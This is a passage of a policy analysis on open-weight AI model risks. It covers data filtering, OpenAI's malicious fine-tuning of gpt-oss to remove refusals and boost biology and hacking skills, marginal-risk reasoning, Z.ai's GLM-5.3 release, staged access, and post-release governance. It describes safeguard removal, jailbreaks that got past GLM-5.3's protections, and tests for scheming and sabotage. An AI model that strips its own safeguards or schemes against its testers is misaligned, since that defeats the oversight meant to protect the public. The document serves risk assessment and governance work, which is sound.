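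Roland and colleagues also tried to teach the removed subjects back to the models. GRAM resisted about as well as filtering and much better than unlearning, but the attack used only about half a million tokens, roughly 600 times fewer than the longest attacks in *Deep Ignorance*. They expect a better-equipped attacker to recover part of the ability. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a similar method that also produces two versions of a model from one training run. Its largest model had only 254 million parameters, and the paper warns that a user may still supply the missing information in a prompt.

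GRAM was designed mainly for a company serving different customers, but a developer could also publish the main part of a model and keep the virology module on its own servers for vetted researchers. The model would then be partly open and partly closed, a case that the argument from control to safety doesn't cover. The developer could still monitor the virology module's use and withdraw it. But it would have to guard the module as closely as any closed model, since anyone who stole that small file could attach it to the public part.

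### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

Filtering has also proved ineffective in gpt-oss, according to research by Wallace and others that Casper and colleagues cite in their March 2026 survey of sixteen open technical problems. The reason is hard to tell because developers seldom disclose how much data they removed or how much effort they spent on filtering. O'Brien and Casper wrote both the survey and Deep Ignorance, so they had some reason to favour the method, yet they list its reliability as an unsolved problem.

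The survey covers five areas: choosing training data, training against tampering, testing models under tampering, releasing them in stages, and tracing them afterwards. On training data, Casper and colleagues see a tentative pattern. Filtering seems to work well when a developer removes a whole field of science or engineering, and poorly for narrow scientific topics and general tendencies such as being rude or complying with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can remove scientific facts because they are precise and appear in a small share of documents, while a model can pick up rudeness from almost any part of its training data.

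Much of the biology relevant to weapons fits this description. A model can write letters, summarise contracts and repair software without knowing how a particular virus spreads. The developer loses some legitimate uses in medicine and research, but most customers wouldn't notice.

Hacking is different because attackers and defenders need nearly the same knowledge. To repair a flaw in a program, a model has to understand the program, find the flaw and work out what an attacker could do with it. A developer that removed all this knowledge from the training data would also remove much of what makes the model good at programming, which many customers pay for. Unlearning has the same problem. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that harmless and hazardous requests in such fields share vocabulary and much of the model's early processing,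 and diverge mostly in its later layers. Erasing the model's ability to answer hazardous requests can therefore damage its ability to answer harmless ones.

GRAM's results on cybersecurity are inconclusive. The module learned from research papers on the subject, while the main part of the model learned from a large collection of ordinary code. Removing the module took away knowledge of the papers, but Roland and colleagues measured how well the model predicted such text, which doesn't show whether it could still find flaws in software. Modern models also learn much of their skill by attempting tasks, as Composer 2 did, and filtering documents doesn't affect what they learn that way.

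Moonshot said it had reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills. The model still matched Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, though it might have done better without the reduction.

Filtering is therefore most promising in biology, where society is slowest to defend itself. In computer security, a successful filter would also hurt defenders such as Hugging Face, which needed a model that could read real attack commands.

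## Deciding whether to publish the weights

An attacker with enough data and skill can undo almost any safeguard built into published weights, so a developer's best chance to prevent harm comes before it publishes them. The developer has to predict what other people could turn the model into, and how much that would add to what they can already do. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss-120b in 2025. A year later, Z.ai had to do it for GLM-5.3, which was much closer to the best closed models at hacking.

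### Testing for the worst case

Developers of open-weight models have often reported how many dangerous requests the finished model refuses. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that such figures describe only the released version, while a determined attacker will use an altered one. Before their employer, OpenAI, released gpt-oss-120b, they tried to build the most dangerous version of it they could, a process they call malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker who has technical expertise, good training software and at least a million dollars for computing, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

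OpenAI first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. Its scores on general tests held up. OpenAI then trained it separately in biology and in hacking. The company skipped self-improvement, which its framework also tracks, because gpt-oss was nowhere near a dangerous level in that area and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

For biology, they trained the model to search the web while it reasoned, since browsing had raised biology scores in OpenAI's earlier work. In early experiments, the model was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the team used o3, a closed OpenAI model, to put errors into existing procedures and trained gpt-oss to spot them. For hacking, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, competition puzzles in which the player breaks into a program or system to find hidden text. The model had a command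 line, security tools and a browser that couldn't open sites with the solutions.

The team compared the result with o3 and, in biology, with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking). OpenAI had placed o3 below "High", the level at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. For the biology tests, the team used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what a criminal might get from o3 by jailbreaking it.

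| Test | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Four biology tests run by OpenAI | One point better on one, worse on three | About equal on two, slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 on one, clearly better on one |
| Four biology tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit | About equal on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser |
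| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | Worse | Not compared |
| Five simulated networks | Neither succeeded without hints | Not compared |

Most of the improvement in biology came from ending the refusals and adding the browser. Neither helped with hacking, because the original model had never refused those tasks and the trained model didn't try to browse 74% of the time. The trained model mostly failed for ordinary reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach. Repeated attempts could make up for some of these failures. The team estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional challenges if it had 367 attempts at each. Someone searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but an intruder on a live network would risk discovery.

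OpenAI could therefore argue that even a well-funded attacker couldn't make gpt-oss much more dangerous than o3, and that people could already download models nearly as good at biology. Wallace and colleagues write that these results contributed to the decision to publish.

The comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because the team altered only its own model, and the other open-weight models might also have improved with the same treatment. But the estimate of gpt-oss's own worst case may be too low, because the training sets were small, the tools were simple, and the team didn't try further pre-training on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. OpenAI's o3 was also no longer the company's most worrying model in biology, since it had begun treating ChatGPT Agent as High in July 2025.

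A new model can also add little danger because the existing danger is already considerable. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management of Open-Weight Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the best open and closed models scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts on its test of practical knowledge about biological threats, so no new model could have stood out by much on that test.

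### Marginal risk and the case for it

OpenAI relied on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define it as the extent to which open models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. They set out six steps for assessing it:

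1. Name the threat, the likely attackers and their resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six may still be right, but on their own they didn't show that open models had made society less safe.

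Kapoor and colleagues also assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low in 2024 for software that finds flaws automatically, because attackers already had free tools for this and defenders could use AI too. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because a fine-tuned image model can run on a phone and makes such pictures far easier to produce than Photoshop does.

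The best argument for judging a release by its marginal risk is that a developer controls only the difference between a world with its model and a world without it. If a model repeats facts about a virus that anyone can read on Wikipedia, withholding the model protects nobody and deprives hospitals and researchers of something useful. A rule based on total risk could forbid a harmless release because the world was already dangerous. Comparing risks also stops people from assuming a closed release is safe. Kapoor and colleagues want critics of an open release to check how well the filters on the closed alternative work.

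GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* calls the approach generally sensible. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends it for dangers that AI makes worse but didn't create, such as cyberattacks, provided the developer states the increase in absolute terms. A 5% rise in heart attack deaths, for example, means far more deaths than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

Kapoor and colleagues don't offer marginal risk as a complete way to decide whether to release a model. Their steps don't weigh benefits against risks or cover dangers nobody has thought of. Their conclusion about finding flaws also rested on the assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, but the publication of GLM-5.3 gave attackers and defenders the same tool at the same time.

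### How small additions compound

Suppose a country suffers 100 serious AI-assisted attacks a year, and ten companies publish models one after another. Each model makes attacks 3% more common than they were just before its release. After the first release there are 103 attacks a year, after the second 106.1, and after the tenth

100 × 1.03¹⁰ ≈ 134

Suppose ten companies publish weights one after another, and each release raises the number of attacks by 3% over the level before it. Starting from 100 attacks, the total rises by about 34%, although each company can truthfully report that it added 3%. A rule that let each company add up to 5% to the current level would allow all ten releases. If the 5% limit were measured from the original 100 attacks, the second release would exceed it by bringing the total to about 106.

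Ten increases of 3% add up to 30% without compounding, so compounding accounts for only four of the 34 points. Most of the problem comes from resetting the starting point after each release. Wallace and colleagues warned that, under their own method, a series of open releases could reach high or critical levels without any one of them making a clear jump. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging each open-weight release against the last a "slippery slope", and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares the result to a frog in slowly heating water. According to *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, developers' safety policies are inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the most dangerous models already available.

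A defender of marginal risk can dispute two assumptions in the invented example. The first is that every release adds a new danger, but a model no more capable than one already on Hugging Face may add almost none. The second is that defences stay the same. If better security cut attacks by 3% after each release, the country would end with about 99 attacks a year, slightly fewer than at the start. Small additions to risk accumulate only if they outpace improvements in defences, so a developer that relies on marginal risk needs some evidence about both.

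A fixed starting point shows the accumulated increase, and Kapoor and colleagues' definition doesn't rule one out. But it doesn't settle whether the tenth company should publish its weights. If the company kept them private, the country would have about 130 attacks instead of 134. The company would give up its release to prevent only a small part of the rise, while its competitors would keep publishing their weights.

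One company's influence can be even smaller when several companies could each cause the same disaster. Commenters on the forum post *marginal risk is bs* disagree about whether, with three to ten leading developers, one developer's share of the danger should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. It can be much smaller. If three companies each had an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe, the overall chance would be 99.2%. Without one of them, it would still be 96%, so each could claim to add just 3.2 percentage points.

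*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* adds that companies might count the models they expect from competitors when they measure marginal risk, and each might then behave recklessly because it expects the others to. Marginal risk is a reasonable guide to whether one company's restraint would help, but a poor guide to whether all of them should slow down, which would take an agreement or a law. Developers could at least report the increase in risk both since the last release and since a fixed year.

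### Matching tests and access to the danger

Spending a million dollars to test one's own model by attacking it makes sense for gpt-oss but would be excessive for a small translation model. Proposals from the past two years therefore adjust the testing, the access or both to how dangerous the model is. Under the framework by Tse and colleagues, only open models that exceed the best closed ones undergo the most intensive checks.

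*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) suggests several levels of access. Most models could stay open to everyone. A model that exceeds a safety threshold but would clearly help science could be released only to credentialed researchers, just as medical databases such as UK Biobank restrict access to patients' records. Other researchers could experiment in a sandbox, a closed environment where they can use the model without receiving its weights. Only the sandbox lets the developer recall the model, because weights given to researchers can leak, as LLaMA's did.

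Özcan and colleagues want common standards because companies now set their own. In 2025 Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might help people make biological or chemical weapons, while DeepSeek published an update of R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. The researchers concede that those benchmarks aren't equivalent to Anthropic's undisclosed weapons tests, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but nobody was required to check before its release.

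*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) bases access on whether a model has passed tests for dangerous abilities, whether its safeguards survive fine-tuning by an attacker, whether anyone keeps records of its origin and use, and whether it has caused incidents. For open weights, it treats surviving fine-tuning as the deciding test. Few current safeguards would pass if the attacker had good data and a moderate budget. On a strict reading, the proposal would let developers publish the weights only of models that are acceptably safe without their safeguards, much like the green zone in Tse and colleagues' framework.

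MAIAM also points out that a test of the original model doesn't carry over to the versions others make by fine-tuning it, compressing it, merging it with another model or connecting it to tools. Worst-case testing is meant to anticipate the most dangerous of these versions, but the developer can't test them all.

Developers also need to know which models need the expensive tests, and they can't rely on size to decide. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had already published. A developer that scaled its testing to a model's size or pre-training cost would have seen no reason to test GLM-5.3 more thoroughly than GLM-5.2.

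### GLM-5.3 from launch to release

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but withheld the weights, offering the model only in hosted form for the time being. Axios reported that selected security partners could use it in controlled environments. Z.ai said it needed two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every improvement over GLM-5.2 to post-training and reports that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected". It calls this capability emergent, which suggests that it appeared by itself. The speed may have surprised Z.ai, but the company had been aiming for improvement. According to Axios, it deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise, and Anthropic says it had prepared hacking challenges before the release.

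| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench (developing attacks) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in 2 hours, out of 869 | 29 | 105 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in 6 hours, out of 869 | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 was slightly better than the two American models at finding flaws but well behind them at turning flaws into attacks (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). This is somewhat reassuring because a defender can repair a flaw without writing an attack. But GLM-5.3 had improved most at writing attacks, solving more than three times as many ExploitGym tasks as GLM-5.2.

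These are Z.ai's figures, and the comparisons between companies are rough. *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by the Italian technology company noze, notes that Z.ai lists only its own model, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max as models it tested itself on ExploitGym. The American models' results came from elsewhere. Z.ai also adjusted the two hours for how fast each model typically produces text, so they aren't actual elapsed time.

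Z.ai also reported that its models had found 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 real software projects, including Android, Windows and macOS (*Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3*, 2026). Researchers from two Chinese universities and several security companies took part in the tests. The article describes more than 1,000 of the flaws as medium to high risk, whereas Axios describes over 1,000 as critical or high. Axios also credits Z.ai's GLM models in general, so GLM-5.3 may not have found them all.

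Z.ai opened a disclosure site on the day of the launch, but Axios doesn't report how many of the flaws software makers had heard about or repaired. That number matters more than the total. Repaired flaws are a success for defenders, but once the weights are public, anyone with suitable hardware can run the same model on the same programs and may find the ones still open.

The weights were on Hugging Face by 28 August. Cornelißen gives that as the publication date, while noze gives 25 August, three days before the deadline. The full model has 753 billion parameters. According to Cornelißen, it needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, more than ordinary laptops have. By 2 September people had downloaded it about 94,000 times and a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, about 441,000 times.

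The full model's licence is close to the permissive MIT licence but adds one condition. If a company and its affiliates took more than $10 billion in revenue over any twelve consecutive months, the company must pass a Z.ai security review before selling others access to the model or fine-tuning of it. Z.ai decides what the review covers. According to noze, the condition exempts companies that only build the model into features of their own products, and services that pass requests on to someone else's servers. GLM-5.3-Flash has the ordinary MIT licence, which requires no review.

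The review could help if it made a large cloud company screen requests, since many customers might use the model there. But the largest cloud companies are the most likely to have security staff already. A criminal can go to a smaller host, run the model privately or ignore the licence.

### What two weeks could achieve

*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that Z.ai described three protections: systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training stays with a downloaded copy, so the extra fortnight could at best make casual misuse harder. Even that seems doubtful, because a month after the release Fasano and colleagues usually got past the safeguards with simple techniques.

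The two weeks were more useful to the security partners. A software company with early access could search its own code before attackers had the model, and Z.ai offered to scan the code of open-source projects. But 2,436 flaws in 14 days is 174 a day. Software makers have to confirm each report, write and test a fix, and get users to install it. Security researchers commonly give them 90 days before publishing a flaw. Project Glasswing's members had Mythos Preview for about four months before GLM-5.3's weights came out.

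The Firefox experiment reported by Epoch AI showed that published fixes can even help attackers until users receive them. Rushing to repair hundreds of programs would produce many such fixes just as the model became public.

Two weeks was also too short for independent testing. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and Anthropic on 29 September, and Pogorelec reported the security company Irregular's results on 30 October. All three came after the weights were public, when an alarming result could warn defenders but couldn't stop the release. Even if these testers had received the model in August, they would have needed more than two weeks at the same pace.

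### Caution or marketing

The delay had commercial advantages for Z.ai. While it kept the weights, no other company could offer the model, and a warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking also advertises its abilities. Moonshot left a similar gap before publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a two-week delay isn't by itself a sign of caution. The licence also fits a commercial motive, because its review applies only to the largest hosting companies, which gives Z.ai some power over the competitors best able to sell the model for less.

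But Z.ai also took some risks. While the American government was considering rules for open models, Z.ai admitted that the model's abilities had exceeded its expectations and that the company couldn't control how people used or modified the weights after release. If only security partners had access, as Axios reported, the company can't have made many sales during the delay. A researcher at Concordia AI knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. Concordia AI later wrote its framework with Z.ai, so it isn't entirely independent.

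Both motives probably played a part, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. Z.ai announced the release date for the weights before the two weeks of testing began, and released them on or before that date. It could have extended the delay if its partners had found something alarming, but it didn't publicly make the release conditional on their findings. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary guardrails with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations must register to use the models most capable of attacking software.

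### Making each step depend on evidence

Thinking Machines, the maker of Inkling, published its policy *A Safe Path to Open Weights* in July 2026. The company would widen access to a model only when the evidence supports doing so, and at each step would choose the most open option the evidence allows. Defenders might get the model first, through an API. Vetted groups could then fine-tune it on the company's servers or, for safety research, examine its internal workings. Monitored public access would follow, and the company might then publish the weights. The policy states that these stages need not end in publication, and that a model the company holds back may become safe to release as defences improve.

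Thinking Machines considers the model and also whether organisations can repair their systems early, catch attacks in progress and use AI to defend themselves. Wallace and colleagues used only test scores to measure how much gpt-oss added to the danger. The wider assessment is better but harder to make, and Thinking Machines hasn't yet said how it would measure organisations' readiness.

Before publishing Inkling and a smaller version, the company ran its own tests and gave four outside organisations early access. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, and FAR.AI for help with weapons and hacking. Apollo Research tested for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model knew when it was being tested. Apollo's tests cover loss of control, which is not among the risks Tse and colleagues identify. The outside testers found no abilities that would meaningfully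 add to the danger from existing open-weight models.

Thinking Machines also fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests and tested them on weapons and hacking again, and they remained comparable to other open-weight models. This test appears milder than OpenAI's, because the company's policy describes removing the refusals but no additional training to make the models better at biology or hacking. A well-funded attacker might get more dangerous capabilities out of Inkling than these tests showed, though probably not much more if OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss is a guide.

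Thinking Machines based its decision to publish on marginal risk. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk because people could already download models that were at least as strong in these areas. This was reasonable for Inkling, but comparing each new model only with those already available lets danger build up over many releases. The company accepts that the balance will change as its models approach the frontier.

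Thinking Machines also has a commercial interest in the stages, because the policy recommends hosted fine-tuning as a step between an API and open weights, and the company sells that service through Tinker. It would therefore lose less by being cautious than a company with no such service would, though that doesn't make hosted fine-tuning a bad step.

Inkling was an easy case because stronger open-weight models already existed, whereas GLM-5.3 was one of the leading models in hacking ability. Thinking Machines has promised a more detailed framework with conditions for stopping a release. For now, its policy doesn't specify what evidence should move a model to the next stage or which results should keep the weights private.

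## Rules that can still act after release

Thinking Machines can hold a model back at any stage until it publishes the weights. After that, preventing misuse is up to the websites that distribute the weights, the companies that run the model for customers, the businesses that modify it, and governments.

| Who acts | On whom | What they can do | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download websites | People who post or fetch models | Remove files, ask for identification | Others post copies elsewhere |
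| Hosting companies | Their own customers | Check identities, filter requests, keep records | Users run the model themselves |
| Developers, through licences | Companies that use or alter the model | Sue over a breach | The terms get lost, and criminals ignore them |
| Investigators, through watermarks and fingerprints | Makers of altered models and AI-written text | Trace a copy to its original | Users strip out the mark |
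| Regulators | Developers, hosts and businesses that modify models | Impose duties, block releases | Orders come too late or don't apply abroad |
| Export officials | Sellers of chips, chipmaking tools and computing time | Refuse licences | Existing copies keep working |

### Taking a model off a website

Most people find open-weight models on a few websites. Tse and colleagues name Hugging Face, GitHub and ModelScope, and consider such sites the natural place to control access once the developer no longer can. A site can delete a model or make people identify themselves before downloading it.

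Exact copies are easy to find. Software can compute a short code, called a hash, from a file's contents, and identical files have the same hash. A user called antirez posted a compressed version of GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face in *glm-5.2-gguf*. Another user, giannisan, posted a copy with the same hash in *GLM-5.2 GGUF for ds4 (SSD streaming, CUDA)*. If Hugging Face had to remove the first file, a search for its hash would find the second.

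But changing a single number in the file changes the hash, and fine-tuning or compression changes billions of numbers. The site must then rely on the uploader's description, which may not exist. antirez's page, for example, had 422 downloads in a month and no description of the model. Deleting a file also doesn't remove the copies people already have. ModelScope belongs to Alibaba, so an American order to remove a model might not affect the copy there.

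Removing altered versions of a model probably does more good than removing the original. People who lack the skill to strip out a model's refusals need to find a version that someone else has stripped. If the main sites deleted those versions quickly, some of these people would give up.

### Hosting companies and the memory a model needs

Some hosting companies run an open-weight model themselves and sell its answers, so they can screen customers and requests much as the developer of a closed model can. Others rent chips to customers who run their own copies, and these companies usually know only that a machine is busy. The American government proposed rules that would have required cloud companies to report certain uses of their machines, but the rules never took effect.

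Hosts matter because the strongest models don't fit on ordinary computers. GLM-5.2 has about 744 billion parameters, and a machine needs enough memory to hold all of them. At one byte each, that is

744 × 10⁹ × 1 byte = 744 gigabytes

Thunder Compute's *How to Run GLM-5.2 Locally with Unsloth* recommends running this version on eight Nvidia H200 chips, a setup hardly anyone has at home. Together the chips have 1,128 gigabytes of memory, which leaves room for the text the model is working on.

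Compression reduces the memory needed by storing each number less precisely. There are eight bits in a byte, so at two bits per parameter the same model would need

744 × 10⁹ × 2/8 bytes = 186 gigabytes

Real files are somewhat larger, because two bits can distinguish only four values and some layers need more precision. Unsloth keeps the important layers of GLM-5, a model of the same size, at 8 or 16 bits. Its "2-bit" file is 241 gigabytes, or about 2.6 bits per parameter.

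| Storage per parameter | Size of the file | A machine that can run it |
|---|---|---|
| Two bytes | 1,488 GB | More than one server with eight H200 chips |
| One byte | 744 GB | One server with eight H200 chips |
| About four bits | 372 to 475 GB | One server with eight older A100 chips |
| About two bits | 241 GB | A Mac with 256 GB of memory |

A Mac can handle the calculations because the model uses only about 40 billion of its parameters for each token. Smaller models are less demanding. In Classmethod's *I tested the practical boundary by running 320B GLM-5.3-Flash*, a 93-gigabyte version of GLM-5.3-Flash ran on a single DGX Spark, an Nvidia desktop computer.

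Heavy compression usually makes a model less accurate, and a desktop computer is slower than a server. These limits matter much more for a long attack, in which one mistake can spoil hours of work, than for writing fraudulent emails. A criminal who wants to run hundreds of attempts at once still needs many chips and will probably have to rent them.

A host's checks therefore cover most ordinary users and some criminals, but that share falls as compression improves and computers get more memory. A compressed version can also appear almost as soon as the original. Unsloth, for example, thanks Z.ai for giving it access to GLM-5 on the day of release.

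### What happens to a licence's terms

Developers can forbid harmful uses in a model's licence and sue companies that break the terms, but some licences don't allow such restrictions. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b under the Apache 2.0 licence along with a separate usage policy. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that the two kinds of document conflict. Apache 2.0 grants broad, unconditional rights and sets out everything people must do when they pass the work on, so it often overrides a separate policy that limits use.

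A developer that wants to limit how its model is used must put the limits in the licence, as Meta does with Llama. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) finds that models with such licences have been taking a larger share of Hugging Face downloads, displacing models with fully permissive ones.

Xu, Ye and colleagues found in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (2026) that these limits tend to disappear from view as people alter models and post the results. The team collected the public records of 2,142,823 models on Hugging Face in October 2025 and used the tags and descriptions to work out which models came from which. They then picked 1,916 original models with ethical limits on use and followed 133,812 descendants through up to ten rounds of fine-tuning, compression, merging and other changes.

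The share of descendants that still showed a restriction fell by half about every 1.31 rounds. After h rounds, the share is roughly

2^(−h/1.31)

which gives 59% after one round, 35% after two and 20% after three.

Xu and colleagues also measured how often an outsider could tell from the public records which terms applied. This was possible for 38% of models after one round, about half at some points between the second and fourth rounds, and only 9% after seven. They call the seventh round the "governance horizon" because the share had fallen below their limit of 20%. The name makes the problem sound more distant than it is, since the records were already inadequate for most models after one round.

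According to *Economies of Open Intelligence*, only about 7% of downloads are of models that have been through two or more rounds of alteration. The losses in the first round or two therefore affect far more users than the collapse at the seventh.

Licence terms have stayed visible for longer in software than in AI models. Xu and colleagues compared AI models with PyPI, the main public library of Python programs, where each program lists the others it depends on in a form computers can read. They scored licences from 0 for fully permissive to 1 for strict. In chains that started with programs scoring 1, the average fell to 0.42 after two steps, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 for the next three. Openness alone therefore doesn't explain why the terms of AI models fade so much.

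Hugging Face could automatically copy a restriction from each model to its descendants. In a simulation by Xu and colleagues, this didn't change the horizon until the site applied the rule to more than half of the models with missing records, because many of them have no ancestor with stated terms. Requiring uploaders to declare a licence had an effect at lower levels of enforcement. The horizon moved to an average of 8.5 rounds when the site enforced this rule for half of the models with missing records, and to 19.8 when it enforced it for three quarters. Part of that gain comes from counting models with no known terms as restricted, which makes the record clear but not necessarily correct.

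Xu and colleagues measured only what outsiders can see. A missing label doesn't cancel a legal duty, and a company may be bound by terms it never saw. But a developer that sues has to show that the defendant's model was derived from its own and that each company in the chain passed the terms on. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) lists conflicts within chains, such as a non-commercial licence followed by one that allows commercial use. It is also uncertain whether copyright protects weights, and if it doesn't, many licences would be much weaker.

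Distillation is even harder to cover, because the student model contains none of the teacher's weights. *Output derivatives clause*, a post on the Open Source Initiative's mailing list, proposes a licence that would also apply to models trained on the original model's answers and require their developers to name the source. The post acknowledges that this doesn't fit the initiative's definition of open source.

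### Tracing copies

If the paperwork is missing, investigators can look for evidence in the model or in what it writes. A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. Suppose a secret rule marks half the possible words at each step as preferred, and the model chooses them slightly more often than it otherwise would. An ordinary text of 200 words would contain about 100 preferred words, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½) ≈ 7. A text with 140 would be more than five standard deviations above the average, which almost never happens by chance.

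The operator of a closed model can add the pattern as the model writes. People who run an open-weight model can skip that step, so the developer has to train the pattern into the weights. Tse and colleagues say fine-tuning or editing can remove it from there.

A fingerprint identifies the model instead of the text. For example, a developer can train a model to give an odd reply to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on a product it suspects of using the model. Cursor's customers did something similar by accident when they noticed references to Kimi in Composer 2. Other methods infer a model's ancestry without a planted phrase, and *Towards Imputation* studies one as a way to fill in missing records.

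Tse and colleagues accept that people can defeat fingerprints and watermarks with some effort, but think these methods make anonymous misuse harder. Even when the methods work, they usually identify a model and not the person using it. If the police learned that a fraudulent email came from GLM-5.3, they would still have about 94,000 early downloads to consider. Fingerprints are more useful against companies that hide which model they built a product on, because a company can be located and has something to lose.

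### Duties in Europe and China

The EU's AI Act is the main law that applies to both the developers of open-weight models and the businesses that modify them. Its duties fall on the "provider" of a general-purpose model. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Act exempts models with a free and open-source licence from its transparency duties, unless they are capable enough to pose "systemic risk". Copyright duties apply to all of these models.

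The most capable open-weight models therefore get no general exemption, although the EU's code relaxes security requirements for closed models that are less capable than a downloadable one. Tse and colleagues write that providers of such open models must evaluate them, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. An open model's developer can do the tests before release as well as a closed model's developer can. Reporting incidents is harder when the developer can't see how people use the model, so it will mostly learn of them from hosts, researchers and the news.

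A business that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider itself if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Cursor would easily exceed that threshold with Composer 2, since about three quarters of the computing power behind the model went into Cursor's own training.

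Someone who fine-tunes away a model's refusals would not reach a threshold based on computing power, because this takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train the original model. Yet it may increase the danger more than anything Cursor did. A regulator could still argue that such a change significantly alters systemic risk, but would first have to find the person responsible.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) recommends making companies that distribute open-weight models commercially liable for foreseeable harm. The proposal builds on the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which already covers software. Such a rule would give hosts a reason to check customers and test altered models before selling access. It wouldn't affect an anonymous volunteer who posts a file for free.

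China's approach relies more on guidance. A national standards committee, TC260, published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls TC260 China's most influential AI standards body and says version 2.0, published a year earlier, was partly a response to the worldwide spread of open-source models. According to Tse and colleagues, the committee wants developers and open-source communities to agree on common rules, tell users about the risks and responsibilities that come with a downloaded model, and specify prohibited uses.

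These recommendations matter more than most because so many leading open-weight models are Chinese. But a list of prohibited uses is a licence term, and Xu and colleagues show that such terms soon disappear from altered copies. The Chinese government's security reviews and proposed export controls could achieve more, because they would apply before a model leaves the country.

### Where export controls can work

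Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models after developers lose control of them, but "only at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is something people can't easily do without and few suppliers provide.

Published weights don't meet this description, since anyone can copy them. American export rules generally don't cover freely available information, and the Commerce Department's short-lived 2025 rule also exempted published weights. The June 2026 order against Anthropic worked because every user depended on the company's servers. A similar order to Z.ai would not disable copies of GLM-5.3 that people had already downloaded.

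Chips, the machines that make them, and rented computing power are better candidates for control. American Action Forum, a think tank, describes how American controls have spread from chips and chipmaking equipment to remote cloud computing. These controls can slow the training of new models, but they do little about models that people already have. A compressed model needs only a good desktop computer to run, and it would be hard to restrict those computers without also restricting ordinary business.

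The controls have had gaps so far. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that China was still the largest market for chipmaking equipment, lawfully bought large numbers of advanced chips, and got around the chip controls by using the cloud. An article in Lawfare points out that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed over three years of tightening restrictions. Just Security argues that controls impose costs and delays but can't determine who leads in AI when open releases spread advances around the world.

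The committee's findings suggest that better enforcement is needed, while the article in Lawfare suggests that denying technology may have sped up Chinese progress. A narrowing gap doesn't show which is right, because nobody knows how large the gap would have been without controls. Closing the cloud route would be a fair test of the controls, and would also restrict people who rent chips to fine-tune a released model for attacks.

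The United States can also put a company on its Entity List, which restricts what others may export to it but not what it publishes. Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, went on the list in January 2025 and has released several leading models since. In July 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) said the administration seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the list.

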